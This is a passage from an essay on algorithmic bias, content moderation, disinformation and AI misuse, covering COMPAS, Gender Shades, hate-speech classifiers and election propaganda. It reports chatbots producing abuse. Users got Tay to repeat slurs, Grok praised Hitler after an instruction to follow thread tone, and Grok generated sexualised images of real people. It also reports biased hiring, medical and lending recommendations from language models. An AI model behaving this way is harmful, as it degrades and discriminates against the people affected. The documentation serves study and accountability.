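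A more obvious defence of COMPAS, that the Black defendants had longer criminal records, explains only part of the difference in scores. Chouldechova (2017) tested it on the same data in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones. After she adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge, they were still 1.7 times as high.

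Neither side could solve a deeper problem with the data, which record new arrests rather than new crimes. In the figures Chouldechova cites, American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people counted as law-abiding in these data probably were not. If police catch Black offenders more often than White ones, some of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing, though nobody can tell how much from arrest records.

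### Why fairness measures conflict

One might hope for a better score that satisfied both ProPublica and Northpointe. Chouldechova proved that there usually cannot be one. Her proof relies on a relation that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of a group who go on to reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people flagged as high risk who reoffend.
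- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the score fails to flag.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags by mistake.

Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 50%, so 500 people will reoffend. The score flags 60% of them, which is 300. Since 60% of the people flagged are reoffenders, the score flags 500 people in all, 200 of whom will not reoffend. There are 500 non-reoffenders in the group, so the false-positive rate is 200/500, or 40%.

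In the second group the base rate is 30%. The score flags 300 people, including 180 of the 300 reoffenders. The other 120 are among the group's 700 non-reoffenders, so the false-positive rate is 120/700, or about 17%. A non-reoffender in the first group is more than twice as likely to be flagged, even though the score is equally reliable for both groups in Northpointe's sense and misses the same share of reoffenders in each.

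Equalizing the false-positive rates would require giving up something else. To lower the first group's rate to 17% without changing the PPV, the score would have to miss 74% of that group's reoffenders instead of 40%. If both groups instead had a false-positive rate of 17% and a false-negative rate of 40%, 78% of the people flagged in the first group would reoffend, compared with 60% in the second. The second group could then fairly complain that a high score was weaker evidence that its members would reoffend.

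Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that give probabilities. They considered three fairness conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score for reoffenders in both groups, and the same average score for non-reoffenders in both groups. All three can hold at once only if the score predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The proof does not depend on the scoring method, so it also applies to a judge who estimates risks in her head.

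The choice between the measures depends partly on what happens to people who get high scores. Chouldechova imagined a rule that gives everyone with a high score the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the gap between two groups' average penalties is then the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties times the difference between the groups' false-positive rates. With ProPublica's figures and penalties of twelve months and none, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half months more on average than White ones. If a high score led to drug treatment or help with housing, the same difference in error rates would be much less worrying, and people wrongly given low scores might have more reason to complain.

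Northpointe's defenders can correctly reply that an unequal false-positive rate does not prove that anyone treated two similar people differently. The rate rises in any group with more people near the cut-off, even if everyone is scored correctly on the evidence. ProPublica's figures alone therefore do not show that COMPAS was prejudiced, but they do show that Black defendants who did not reoffend were wrongly labelled higher risk more often than white defendants who did not reoffend.

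### Faces and hospital patients

Some biases involve no such conflict. They are plain failures, and correcting them costs no group anything.

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Developers had been judging face-analysis systems on collections of photographs in which most subjects were lighter-skinned, 79.6% in one standard collection and 86.2% in another. Buolamwini and Gebru built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and graded skin type on a scale that dermatologists use. The programs' overall accuracy was between 88% and 94%. The error rate for lighter-skinned men was at most 0.8%, but for darker-skinned women it reached 34.7%. Testing by skin type alone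 or gender alone would have shown a smaller difference, because the programs did worse on darker-skinned people and on women, and worst on darker-skinned women.

All three companies soon released new versions. Buolamwini and Deborah Raji tested these the next year and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 18 and 30 percentage points. It is hard to find an academic study of any kind of AI risk that changed products so quickly. (Gebru went on to help lead Google's work on AI ethics, until her departure in 2020 over a paper about language models.)

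*Gender Shades* measured how often software misjudged gender in a set of photographs, which is a fairly minor task, and it did not measure harm to people. The harm is easier to see when police use related software to identify suspects. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family because a face-recognition program had matched his driving-licence photograph to a blurred image of a shoplifter, though Williams had not been at the scene. Most of the known wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States have been of Black people, but there are too few cases to show how much of the problem comes from the software and how much from officers who trusted it.

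Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues came closer to measuring harm itself in a 2019 study in *Science*. American hospitals used a commercial program to choose patients with complex needs for extra care, such as more time with nurses. The team compared the program's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. Among patients who scored just high enough for automatic selection, the Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than the White patients, which meant that Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help.

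The program did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient would cost, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more. But hospitals and insurers spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a White patient with the same number of illnesses, because of worse access to care and, possibly, worse treatment. The program predicted costs accurately for both groups, so it would have passed the test that Northpointe proposed for COMPAS. Like King Midas, the developers had asked for the wrong thing, and their program was already being used to decide which patients got a nurse.

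Obermeyer's team calculated that selecting patients by health instead would raise the share of Black patients among those chosen automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of cost and health, the bias fell by 84%. This case is the strongest of the three because the team examined a real decision, compared it with an independent measure of need, and found the cause of the bias.

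### From formulas to power and law

A definition of fairness can be used to compare the errors a risk score makes about Black and White defendants, but it does not settle whether courts should hold people in jail for crimes they might commit, who sets the cut-off, or how a defendant can challenge a score when the seller keeps the method secret. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, objected that the secrecy of COMPAS's method kept him from challenging his score. In 2016 the state's supreme court ruled that judges could keep using COMPAS, provided they received written warnings about its limits and did not base a sentence on it alone.

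Lawyers were prominent in the field from the beginning. DATACTIVE's *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018* observes that many of the committee chairs at the first conference were law professors, and that Sweeney's opening talk described technology as the new policy because automated systems now make so many decisions. Even so, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, found that machine learning and quantitative work on fairness dominated the conference's papers from 2018 to 2021, at the expense of policy and governance. They also surveyed people connected with the conference, who generally thought it had had less practical effect than expected. Respondents wanted closer work with the people these systems affect, more respect for methods from outside computer science, and more openness about the conference's links with industry.

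Only 60 of the 918 people contacted replied, so the answers may mostly reflect the views of the dissatisfied. They also show how politically narrow the community was. Of the 54 respondents who described their politics, two thirds chose "liberal", the next most common answer was "socialist", and nobody chose "conservative" or "libertarian". This narrowness probably affects which kinds of unfairness researchers look for, though not the arithmetic of false positives, and it made the field easy to attack once governments changed.

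The organisers had already tried to broaden the discussion. *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020* (Shin, 2020) describes new sessions at the Barcelona meeting where people from different disciplines and professions could question the field's assumptions. Such efforts rest on the idea that people affected by a system know things about it that its builders do not. A defendant, for example, knows whether they missed a court date because they were fleeing or because they missed the bus. Deciding how these people should take part, and when they should be able to refuse a system altogether, is much harder.

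### The case for putting bias first

People concerned about algorithmic bias argue, first, that the harm has already happened and doesn't need to be forecast. The commission that investigated St George's could estimate how many applicants had lost interviews, and the school could write to them. The patients in Obermeyer's study were already ill. Anyone who doubts these findings can ask for the data and repeat the calculation, as several researchers did with ProPublica's data.

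They also argue that a program that learns from past decisions will tend to disadvantage the same people those decisions did, and that its results then become part of the next set of records. A man from a heavily policed district has more arrests, so he gets a higher risk score and is more likely to wait for his trial in jail. He may lose his job there, which makes another arrest more likely. People in his position usually have the least money and time to contest a score, and they may never find out that they were given one.

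Silva and Oduro (2026) make the most demanding version of the argument in *Whose Safety?*. They contend that under the narrow meaning of "AI safety", a threat to everyone counts as a disaster while a threat to Black people counts only as bias, and that nobody can achieve safety without addressing anti-Black racism. They used language models to classify 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by title and abstract. Of the 2,182 whose main subject was safety, eight mentioned race and none made it central.

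The second number is weaker evidence than it seems, because the classification instructions defined research on discrimination as ethics and gave each paper only one category. A paper mainly about racial harm would therefore normally have been excluded from safety by definition. The first number is stronger evidence, because a paper on alignment could easily have mentioned race in passing. The moral claim doesn't depend on either number. Someone who thinks extinction would be worse than any injustice can still agree that people have a reason to attend to an injustice happening now that doesn't apply to a possible disaster.

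An obvious objection to these criticisms is that automated systems should be compared with the human decisions they replaced. Sweeney cites a well-known American experiment of 2003 in which human employers gave 50% more callbacks to résumés with White-sounding names. Chouldechova, whose theorem critics of COMPAS often quote, pointed to a large body of research in which statistical scores were more accurate than professional judgment, and warned against abandoning them because of bad headlines. A biased program might still be an improvement. But a person turned down by one prejudiced manager can apply elsewhere, while applying elsewhere is little help if every employer in the city has bought the same software.

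### Is fairness too vague to build?

Engineers sometimes object that "be fair" is not a specification. They can make a system faster or more accurate, but the instruction doesn't tell them what to do to make it just.

The field has produced some very exact requirements. American employment regulators use a rule of thumb called the adverse impact test, under which a practice is suspect if one group's success rate is less than 80% of another's. If half of the male applicants get an interview, at least 40% of the female applicants should. A program can check this in a fraction of a second. But the rule can miss small differences. The oldest model in Gao and colleagues' hiring tests favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, and would fail the 80% test only if fewer than about 11% of the White-named candidates got a yes.

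The difficult part is deciding which requirement to impose, and the theorems prove that engineering can't remove the need to decide. The requirements can still be precise. A building code also reflects a political choice about how much safety is worth paying for, and builders can follow it once somebody has made that choice. There are also methods for turning a value into a design. *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach* describes Friedman's method, which moves back and forth between identifying the values at stake, studying the people affected, and examining the technology.

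The objection is stronger against the field's larger demands, since no one can write a test for whether a system redistributes power. But many of these demands are meant for courts, legislatures and employers rather than programmers. These institutions decide whether to use a risk score, and they can act on a demand for a right of appeal or an independent audit.

A New York City law, in force since 2023, requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish the results. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a 2024 study and found audit reports from only 18. A missing report doesn't necessarily mean an employer broke the law, because the law lets employers decide for themselves whether their software plays a large enough part in hiring decisions to be covered.

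### Bias in language models

COMPAS and the hospital program each performed a single task. Companies can now use a general language model to make hiring, medical or lending decisions, even though nobody trained it for that purpose. Researchers have tested such models much as Sweeney tested Google, by changing only a person's identity.

Recent results on hiring are mixed. In a 2025 study, Jiafu An and colleagues had several models score about 361,000 résumés. The models gave women higher scores than equally qualified men, but gave Black men lower scores. These differences could change a candidate's chance of getting a job by one to three percentage points. As with *Gender Shades*, testing for race or gender alone would have missed part of this pattern. The newer models that Gao and colleagues tested no longer favoured White names, possibly because developers had trained the bias away and sometimes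 overcorrected.

Mahmud Omar and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same symptoms but a different description of the patient. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients described as Black, homeless or gay than for the same patients without the label. For some groups of gay and transgender patients, they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often as doctors thought necessary. Patients described as rich were more likely to get advanced scans. Since some groups received too much treatment and others too little, equalising a single approval rate would not fix the bias.

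In 2024, Donald Bowen and colleagues at Lehigh University altered the race and credit score on real American mortgage applications. Models from three leading companies recommended more refusals and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White applicants, especially when the applicant's credit was poor. Telling the model to make unbiased decisions removed the difference in approvals, but not all of the difference in interest rates.

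These results come from experiments, and a bank or hospital would normally use other checks alongside a model. Companies have also since replaced most of the models tested. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that a bias can change direction within one or two model generations, so an audit of last year's model is weak evidence about this year's, whether or not it found bias.

The usual safeguard is to have a person make the final decision. Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington tested this safeguard in 2025 by asking 528 people to choose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, the participants chose White and non-White candidates about equally often. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them up to 90% of the time.

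## Disinformation and hate speech: harmful content at scale

Employees of internet companies were the first people to deal with online abuse on a large scale, and one of their first big problems was fraud. In 1999 the auction site eBay announced a "trust and safety" programme to reassure strangers who were sending each other money and goods. In 2002 it put a former federal prosecutor in charge of a team that tried to spot fraudulent sales before the buyer paid.

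This work differs from computer security because the abuser often uses a product exactly as its designers intended. When a messaging app delivers a threat to somebody's family, there is no faulty code to repair. The company has to decide which messages it will refuse to carry, then find them among millions of harmless ones.

### A profession that kept its methods private

The name "trust and safety" came into use between 1999 and 2010, according to the Trust & Safety Professional Association's *Introduction to Trust & Safety*. Companies said little about their methods, partly because publishing detailed rules helps people evade them, so outsiders misunderstood the work. In *A Pre-History of the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA)*, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls that in 2017 he read a draft of the bill that became FOSTA, an American law on online sex trafficking, and was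 stunned by how little its drafters knew about how internet companies moderate content. From 2018 he and others held conferences where staff from rival companies described their work in public, and the association grew out of these.

By then governments were losing patience with platforms. Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) of 2017 required large platforms to remove clearly illegal posts or risk fines of up to €50 million. No company could hire enough people to read every post, so platforms increasingly relied on classifiers.

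### How a hate-speech classifier works

*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) gives an unusually full account of building a classifier to find personal attacks among 63 million comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages. The three researchers worked at the foundation behind Wikipedia and at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary.

They began by collecting comments. Only about 1% of randomly chosen comments were attacks, too few to train a classifier, so they added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for attacking others, about 17% of which were attacks. At least ten paid online workers then judged each of the 115,737 comments. The workers often disagreed, and the team trained the classifier to predict the share who saw an attack. If seven out of ten did, the target was 0.7 instead of a yes. This also made the classifier better at predicting the majority's judgment.

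In training, the program broke each comment into short strings of characters and adjusted the weight of each string until its output came close to the workers' judgments. This method works well on disguised spellings, since "id10t" still shares pieces with "idiot". Once trained, the program estimated the share of workers who would call a new comment an attack, as a score from 0 to 1. On comments outside its training data, it did about as well as the pooled judgment of three workers.

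Somebody has to choose the score above which a comment counts as an attack. Wulczyn and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.425, which gave a precision of 0.63 (the share of flagged comments that really were attacks) and a recall of 0.63 (the share of attacks that were flagged). Precision is the same quantity as the PPV in the dispute over COMPAS. In 100,000 random comments containing 900 attacks, the classifier would flag 900 comments, of which 567 would be attacks and 333 would not. It would also miss 333 attacks. Because the two kinds of error are equal in number, the total flagged matches the total number of attacks, which suits a researcher who wants to count them. A moderator who deletes comments automatically would want a higher threshold, and one who only wants a list of comments to check might prefer a lower one.

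Abuse is harder to detect than these figures indicate because it is rare. Suppose a classifier with the same error rates were used on a site where only 0.29% of posts broke the rules. In 100,000 posts, it would catch 183 of the 290 offending posts and wrongly flag about 339 others, so its precision would drop from 63% to 35%.

Wulczyn and colleagues also asked who defines the truth that a classifier learns. They knew little about the 4,053 workers who judged the comments, and Wikipedia's own editors might have reached different judgments.

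### Perspective

Jigsaw turned this line of work into Perspective, a free tool launched in 2017. Websites sent it comments, and it returned a score for toxicity, which Jigsaw defined as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language "likely to make people leave a discussion". The *New York Times* used Perspective to moderate readers' comments, and at its peak the tool handled 500 million requests a day. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) described a version that used a single model for many languages. Jigsaw tested this model on disguised spellings and abuse written in emoji.

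Perspective API also became the standard tool for measuring toxicity in research, although it was never good enough for that role. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it. Early versions scored the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic, and later researchers found that it penalised some dialects. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Jigsaw had scaled the scores to a collection in which half the comments were toxic, unlike any real comment section. A score of 0.8 therefore did not mean an 80% chance of harm, although readers could easily take it that way.

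Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. When researchers rescored a well-known set of test prompts with a later version, the number rated toxic fell by 49%, although the prompts were the same. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and cites lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. After that date nobody will be able to repeat the old measurements. Hartmann and colleagues fairly point out that Jigsaw published more about its tool's faults than its competitors did about theirs, so the amount of criticism does not show that Perspective was worse.

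### One day on Twitter

Most tests of classifiers use datasets in which hate speech is much more common than it is on social media. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead used random samples of all tweets posted on 21 September 2022, labelled by trained annotators. Average precision, which summarises a classifier's precision across all thresholds, was 87.2% on short sentences written to test classifiers, 40% on academic datasets, and 9.4% on the randomly sampled tweets. Many of the false alarms came from swearing and insults that attacked no group, and from tweets that only mentioned or quoted hate speech.

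This seems to rule out leaving moderation to machines, but they can still be useful for sorting tweets for human reviewers. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of the same day, found that about half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. A reviewer who read only those would find roughly one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 when reading at random.

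They also found that about 80% of the hateful tweets were still on Twitter five months later, and that tweets calling for violence were no more likely to have disappeared than the rest. After adjusting for other differences, scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content 17 points more likely, while hate speech was not clearly more likely to disappear. They estimated that software and human reviewers together could prevent 80% of exposure to hate in English for about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue, though that figure comes from a simulation and depends on its assumptions about wages and reviewing speed. Still, it is hard to explain the difference between scams and hate by technical difficulty alone. Platforms also have commercial reasons to tolerate abuse. When researchers hid toxic posts from people's feeds, those people spent less time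 on the site.

### Propaganda after 2016, and deepfakes

Moderators mostly reviewed one post at a time. The 2016 American election drew attention to a different problem, campaigns in which each post might be harmless but the authors lied about who they were. Staff of the Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, had posed as American activists on social media. Facebook later estimated that up to 126 million people might have seen their posts.

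Investigators at platforms, universities and think tanks learned to find such campaigns by looking for what the accounts had in common. Dozens might have opened on the same day, posted the same sentences, or stopped posting outside Russian office hours. Alex Stamos, whose security team at Facebook had investigated the Russian campaign, founded the Stanford Internet Observatory in 2019 to do this work in public.

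It is easier to find a disinformation campaign than to show that it worked. In a 2023 paper, Gregory Eady and colleagues matched survey answers from about 1,500 American Twitter users with the Russian posts in their feeds. Just 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and most of the heavily exposed users were already strong Republicans. The researchers found no measurable effect on attitudes or voting. They studied only one platform and could have missed a small effect, but audience figures in the millions are a poor guide to influence.

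Deepfakes arrived in late 2017, when a Reddit user called "deepfakes" posted pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron soon warned about faked videos of politicians. They also warned that a politician caught on a genuine recording could dismiss it as fake, which they called the "liar's dividend". But women have remained the main targets. Bengio and colleagues cite one estimate that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic. They also cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, in which 2.2% said someone had made fake intimate images of them.

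### Tay and Grok

In all these cases, people wrote the abuse or chose to make it. Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016, was an early case of a machine producing abuse itself. Tay imitated a 19-year-old woman and, as Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* explains, used people's replies to refine its conversation. Hostile users exploited this. Within 24 hours Tay was posting racist and sexist slurs, and Microsoft took it offline. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes the company's apology for tweets that "do not represent who we are".

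Some of Tay's worst posts came from users telling it to repeat what they typed, more than from anything it had learned. Others were its own answers to ordinary questions. Microsoft had already run a similar chatbot in China for some 40 million people without such trouble. The company had prepared Tay for several kinds of abuse but not for this one, which anyone with experience moderating a public forum would probably have expected.

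Nine years later Grok, a much more capable chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, did something similar. Grok replies to users publicly on Musk's platform X, formerly Twitter. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI told Grok over the 4 July weekend in 2025 not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and repeated the old slander that Jews run Hollywood. *Musk's AI company scrubs posts after Grok chatbot makes comments praising Hitler* (Associated Press, 2025) quotes Musk's explanation that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

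That was at best half of the explanation. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI blamed an update that had restored outdated instructions for 16 hours. These told Grok to match the tone of the post it was answering and not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Grok therefore added more hate speech to threads that already contained it. It also made some Nazi references that nobody had asked for. Much of the damage came from a few sentences supplied by Grok's operator, whereas Tay had been corrupted by what its users typed. The usual trust and safety remedies, such as suspending an abuser's account, are not much help when the company's own account is posting the hate speech.

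### The case for starting with misuse

People in this strand argue that AI is already being misused and that they know more than anyone about fighting that misuse. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025) makes this case by drawing on fifteen years in the field, including a period at TikTok. Platforms spent two decades on problems that AI companies now treat as new. They learned that people will find harmful uses for any product that becomes popular enough, that safety features cost much more to add after release, and that engineers who don't know a country's slang and politics will remove too much content there and miss the worst of it. She thinks AI companies could save years and prevent harm by starting from these lessons.

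Companies, for example, share "hashes", digital fingerprints of known terrorist videos or images of child abuse. When one company identifies a video, others can block copies without exchanging the video itself. Vykhrest points out that companies had no formal way to do this for terrorist material until they set up a joint forum, after years of posts from Islamic State.

Generative AI weakens this defence because a newly generated image has no known fingerprint. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users asked Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. A trust and safety team could have predicted this use before release. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of sexualised images of children at 23,000 or more, based on research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. A European Union ban on AI tools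 that undress people took effect in December 2026, though Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed new rules or only the will to enforce existing ones.

If two decades of practice left four out of five hateful tweets online, an AI company might reasonably doubt how much it can learn from that experience. The figures for scams suggest that experience helps when a company chooses to pay to apply it, but doesn't give the company a reason to do so.

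### Did AI flood politics with lies?

OpenAI partly held back GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared people would use the model to mass-produce deceptive text. Ben Buchanan and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tested its successor, GPT-3, in their 2021 report *Truth, Lies, and Automation*. They gave it a propagandist's tasks, such as writing many variations on one claim or messages meant to turn groups against each other. GPT-3 did best when a person chose among its outputs. The share of survey participants who opposed sanctions on China doubled after they read five short GPT-3 messages that the researchers had picked.

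In January 2023 Josh Goldstein and colleagues at CSET, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory published a broader forecast. They expected language models to make propaganda cheaper, so more groups would try it and campaigns could grow without hiring more writers. Campaigns would also be harder to detect, because investigators had relied on finding repeated sentences and a model can word every post differently. They were cautious about how much of this would happen. Others were less cautious, and in January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years.

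More than half the world's people lived in countries that held elections in 2024, but the predicted surge in AI disinformation did not occur. There were real cases, such as a January robocall that imitated President Biden's voice and told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in their primary. But Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They thought most of the deceptive ones could have been made cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute found only 27 AI-made fakes that spread widely during the British, French and European Parliament elections.

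These counts include only what somebody recognised as AI-made. Fake text is much harder to recognise than fake video. In one experiment, people took GPT-4o for a human 77% of the time after five minutes of conversation. So AI-written posts were probably more common than the counts show, though it is less likely that they had a large effect that nobody noticed.

Weak persuasion doesn't explain why the predicted flood of AI disinformation hasn't appeared. Goldstein and colleagues later tested their forecast on 8,221 Americans, using real covert propaganda and articles that GPT-3 wrote on the same themes. According to Bengio and colleagues' summary, the real propaganda raised agreement by 23 percentage points and the GPT-3 articles raised it by 21.2.

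Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran much larger experiments in 2025. In these, 76,977 people in Britain rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and most then talked with one of 19 language models that tried to change their minds. The statements covered 707 issues. Bengio and colleagues report that the conversations shifted the average rating by about 12 points on this scale, compared with a control group. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.8 points, so a hundredfold increase would add only about 3.6.

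Extra training aimed at persuasion mattered more, making models up to 51% more persuasive, as did better instructions, which made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added little. A group with a modest budget could therefore build a persuasive model without access to the best models. The models persuaded people mainly by filling their replies with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made those claims less accurate.

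Opinions about famous politicians are harder to change. In an experiment by Hause Lin and colleagues before the 2024 American election, a model arguing for Kamala Harris in conversation shifted likely Trump voters toward her by about four points on a 100-point scale. Similar conversations in Canada and Poland produced shifts of about ten points.

The people in these experiments had agreed to take part and concentrated for several minutes. A propagandist has to compete for attention with everything else on people's phones, and Bengio and colleagues note that getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it. Voters also hear from the other side. The early forecasts were right that machines could write propaganda about as well as people, but writing was never the main expense. Reaching people could become easier as they take more of their political questions to chatbots,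 because they would already be seeking out the model's answers.

Distribution is less of a problem for anyone who can buy advertising. Nieman Lab, citing Poynter, reported in November 2026 that campaigns and their allies had spent $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts in that month's US midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024. The multiple is so large partly because the implied 2024 figure is only around $60,000. Republican-affiliated groups paid for about 90% of the adverts. In October *Fortune* reported that the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 political videos made at least partly with AI, and that more than 70% of them did not disclose its use.

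Some of these videos used AI only in place of stock footage, which need not deceive anyone. Others were deepfakes, including one that showed a Senate candidate in Texas delivering an invented monologue. The forecasters' account of anonymous foreign networks was incomplete, since the biggest known spenders were American political groups. Neither the spending nor the missing labels show that an advert changed a vote. Labels might not help much. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, warnings raised the share of AI-made videos that people correctly identified from 10.7% to 21.6%.

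### Who decides what is hateful or false?

Critics object that people in power apply the labels "disinformation" and "hate speech" to speech they dislike, and they have good examples. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts claiming that COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped in May, when the American government was investigating whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory. Mark Zuckerberg later wrote that the Biden administration had pressed his company to take down posts about the pandemic, including jokes. In January 2025 President Trump signed an order accusing the previous administration of censorship under the guise of fighting misinformation. The Danish lawyer Jacob Mchangama has documented how authoritarian governments copied parts of NetzDG, which even Vykhrest calls excessively blunt.

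A law against harmful content can protect a president as well as a minority, depending on the country. A Turkish court, for example, banned Grok on the day xAI was deleting the chatbot's praise of Hitler. Prosecutors had complained about its vulgar remarks on President Erdoğan and the country's founder, Atatürk.

Careful researchers also disagree about what to label hate speech. *HateDay* included attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", which made up as much as 66% of the hate speech it found in German. The 2026 audit followed Twitter's own policy instead. For the same day on Twitter, *HateDay* put hate speech at 0.7% of posts on average, and the audit put it at 0.29%. The different definitions probably explain part of this gap, though the samples also differed.

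Defenders of moderation have a fairly strong reply for some kinds of content. Fraud, threats and sexual images of children are crimes almost everywhere, and few critics want platforms to carry them. Investigators can also remove a propaganda network because its accounts lie about who runs them, without judging whether its posts are true. For hate speech short of a threat, Tonneau and colleagues suggest showing a post to fewer people instead of deleting it, and leaving the decision to several trained reviewers. Doing nothing can also harm free speech. In a survey by the Wikimedia Foundation, 54% of people who had experienced harassment on its projects said they took part less afterwards.

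The reply is weak when a moderator has to decide whether a disputed claim is true while the evidence is still coming in. Facebook made this kind of mistake about the virus, and neither a better classifier nor a second reviewer would have prevented it. A right of appeal helps, as does requiring platforms to disclose what governments ask them to remove, but moderators will still get some of these decisions wrong.

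The critics have gained considerable political ground. The Stanford Internet Observatory lost most of its staff in 2024 after lawsuits and a congressional investigation. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its American fact-checking programme, and it did so that April. Zuckerberg said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased. Hartmann and colleagues report that platforms more widely have cut moderators and loosened their rules since 2024. Regulators outside the United States have kept up the pressure on platforms. Ofcom, the British media regulator, still had serious concerns in October 2026 about how X removes illegal hate and terrorist content, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). On Tonneau and colleagues' evidence, replacing human reviewers with software is likely to harm free expression, although companies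 often present the change as a defence of it, because classifiers working alone remove more legitimate posts. They also leave more hateful posts online.

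## How language models brought the three concerns together

Platforms had built classifiers to judge what people wrote, but between 2018 and 2022 language models became good enough to write fluent text themselves on almost any subject. A single model could repeat a stereotype, insult somebody and draft propaganda. These models were also the most general AI systems that existential risk researchers had been able to experiment with. All three groups therefore began to study the same models, though for different reasons.

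### Existential-risk institutes write about propaganda

In February 2017 a workshop at Oxford brought together specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity and counter-terrorism. A year later 26 people published a report based on it. Eleven of them worked at the Future of Humanity Institute or its Cambridge counterpart, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and three more worked at OpenAI.

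*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) covered only the deliberate use of AI to harm others, with technology that already existed or might plausibly exist within five years. Superintelligence was outside its scope. Brundage and colleagues distinguished malicious use from algorithmic bias, which they described as unintentional and thought had received more attention, and from AI safety, which they took to be about accidents.

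Their main argument was that AI would reduce the labor needed to deceive people. A fraudster who writes personal letters has to choose between reaching many people and writing to each one convincingly, but can do both if a machine writes the letters. They expected the same to happen to propaganda, which then relied on bots that people controlled by hand or programmed very simply. AI could write false news stories, fake a video of a politician, and pick out the voters most likely to believe either. Authoritarian governments would benefit most, because they do well when nobody trusts any source.

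Among other remedies, Brundage and colleagues suggested that researchers assess the risks of some work before publishing it, and perhaps share the most dangerous systems only under licence. This was unusual in a field that normally published everything.

Researchers have since replaced many of these scenarios with measurements, such as the counts of AI fakes in the 2024 elections and the persuasion experiments of 2025. The report probably had a more lasting effect in making misuse a normal subject for people who had come to AI through concern about existential risk.

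### GPT-2 and the reasons for holding it back

Three of the 26 authors, Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, soon had a chance to try the proposal about publication. In February 2019 they and four others signed OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, which announced GPT-2. The model had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. On popular subjects such as Brexit, it wrote a reasonable passage about half the time.

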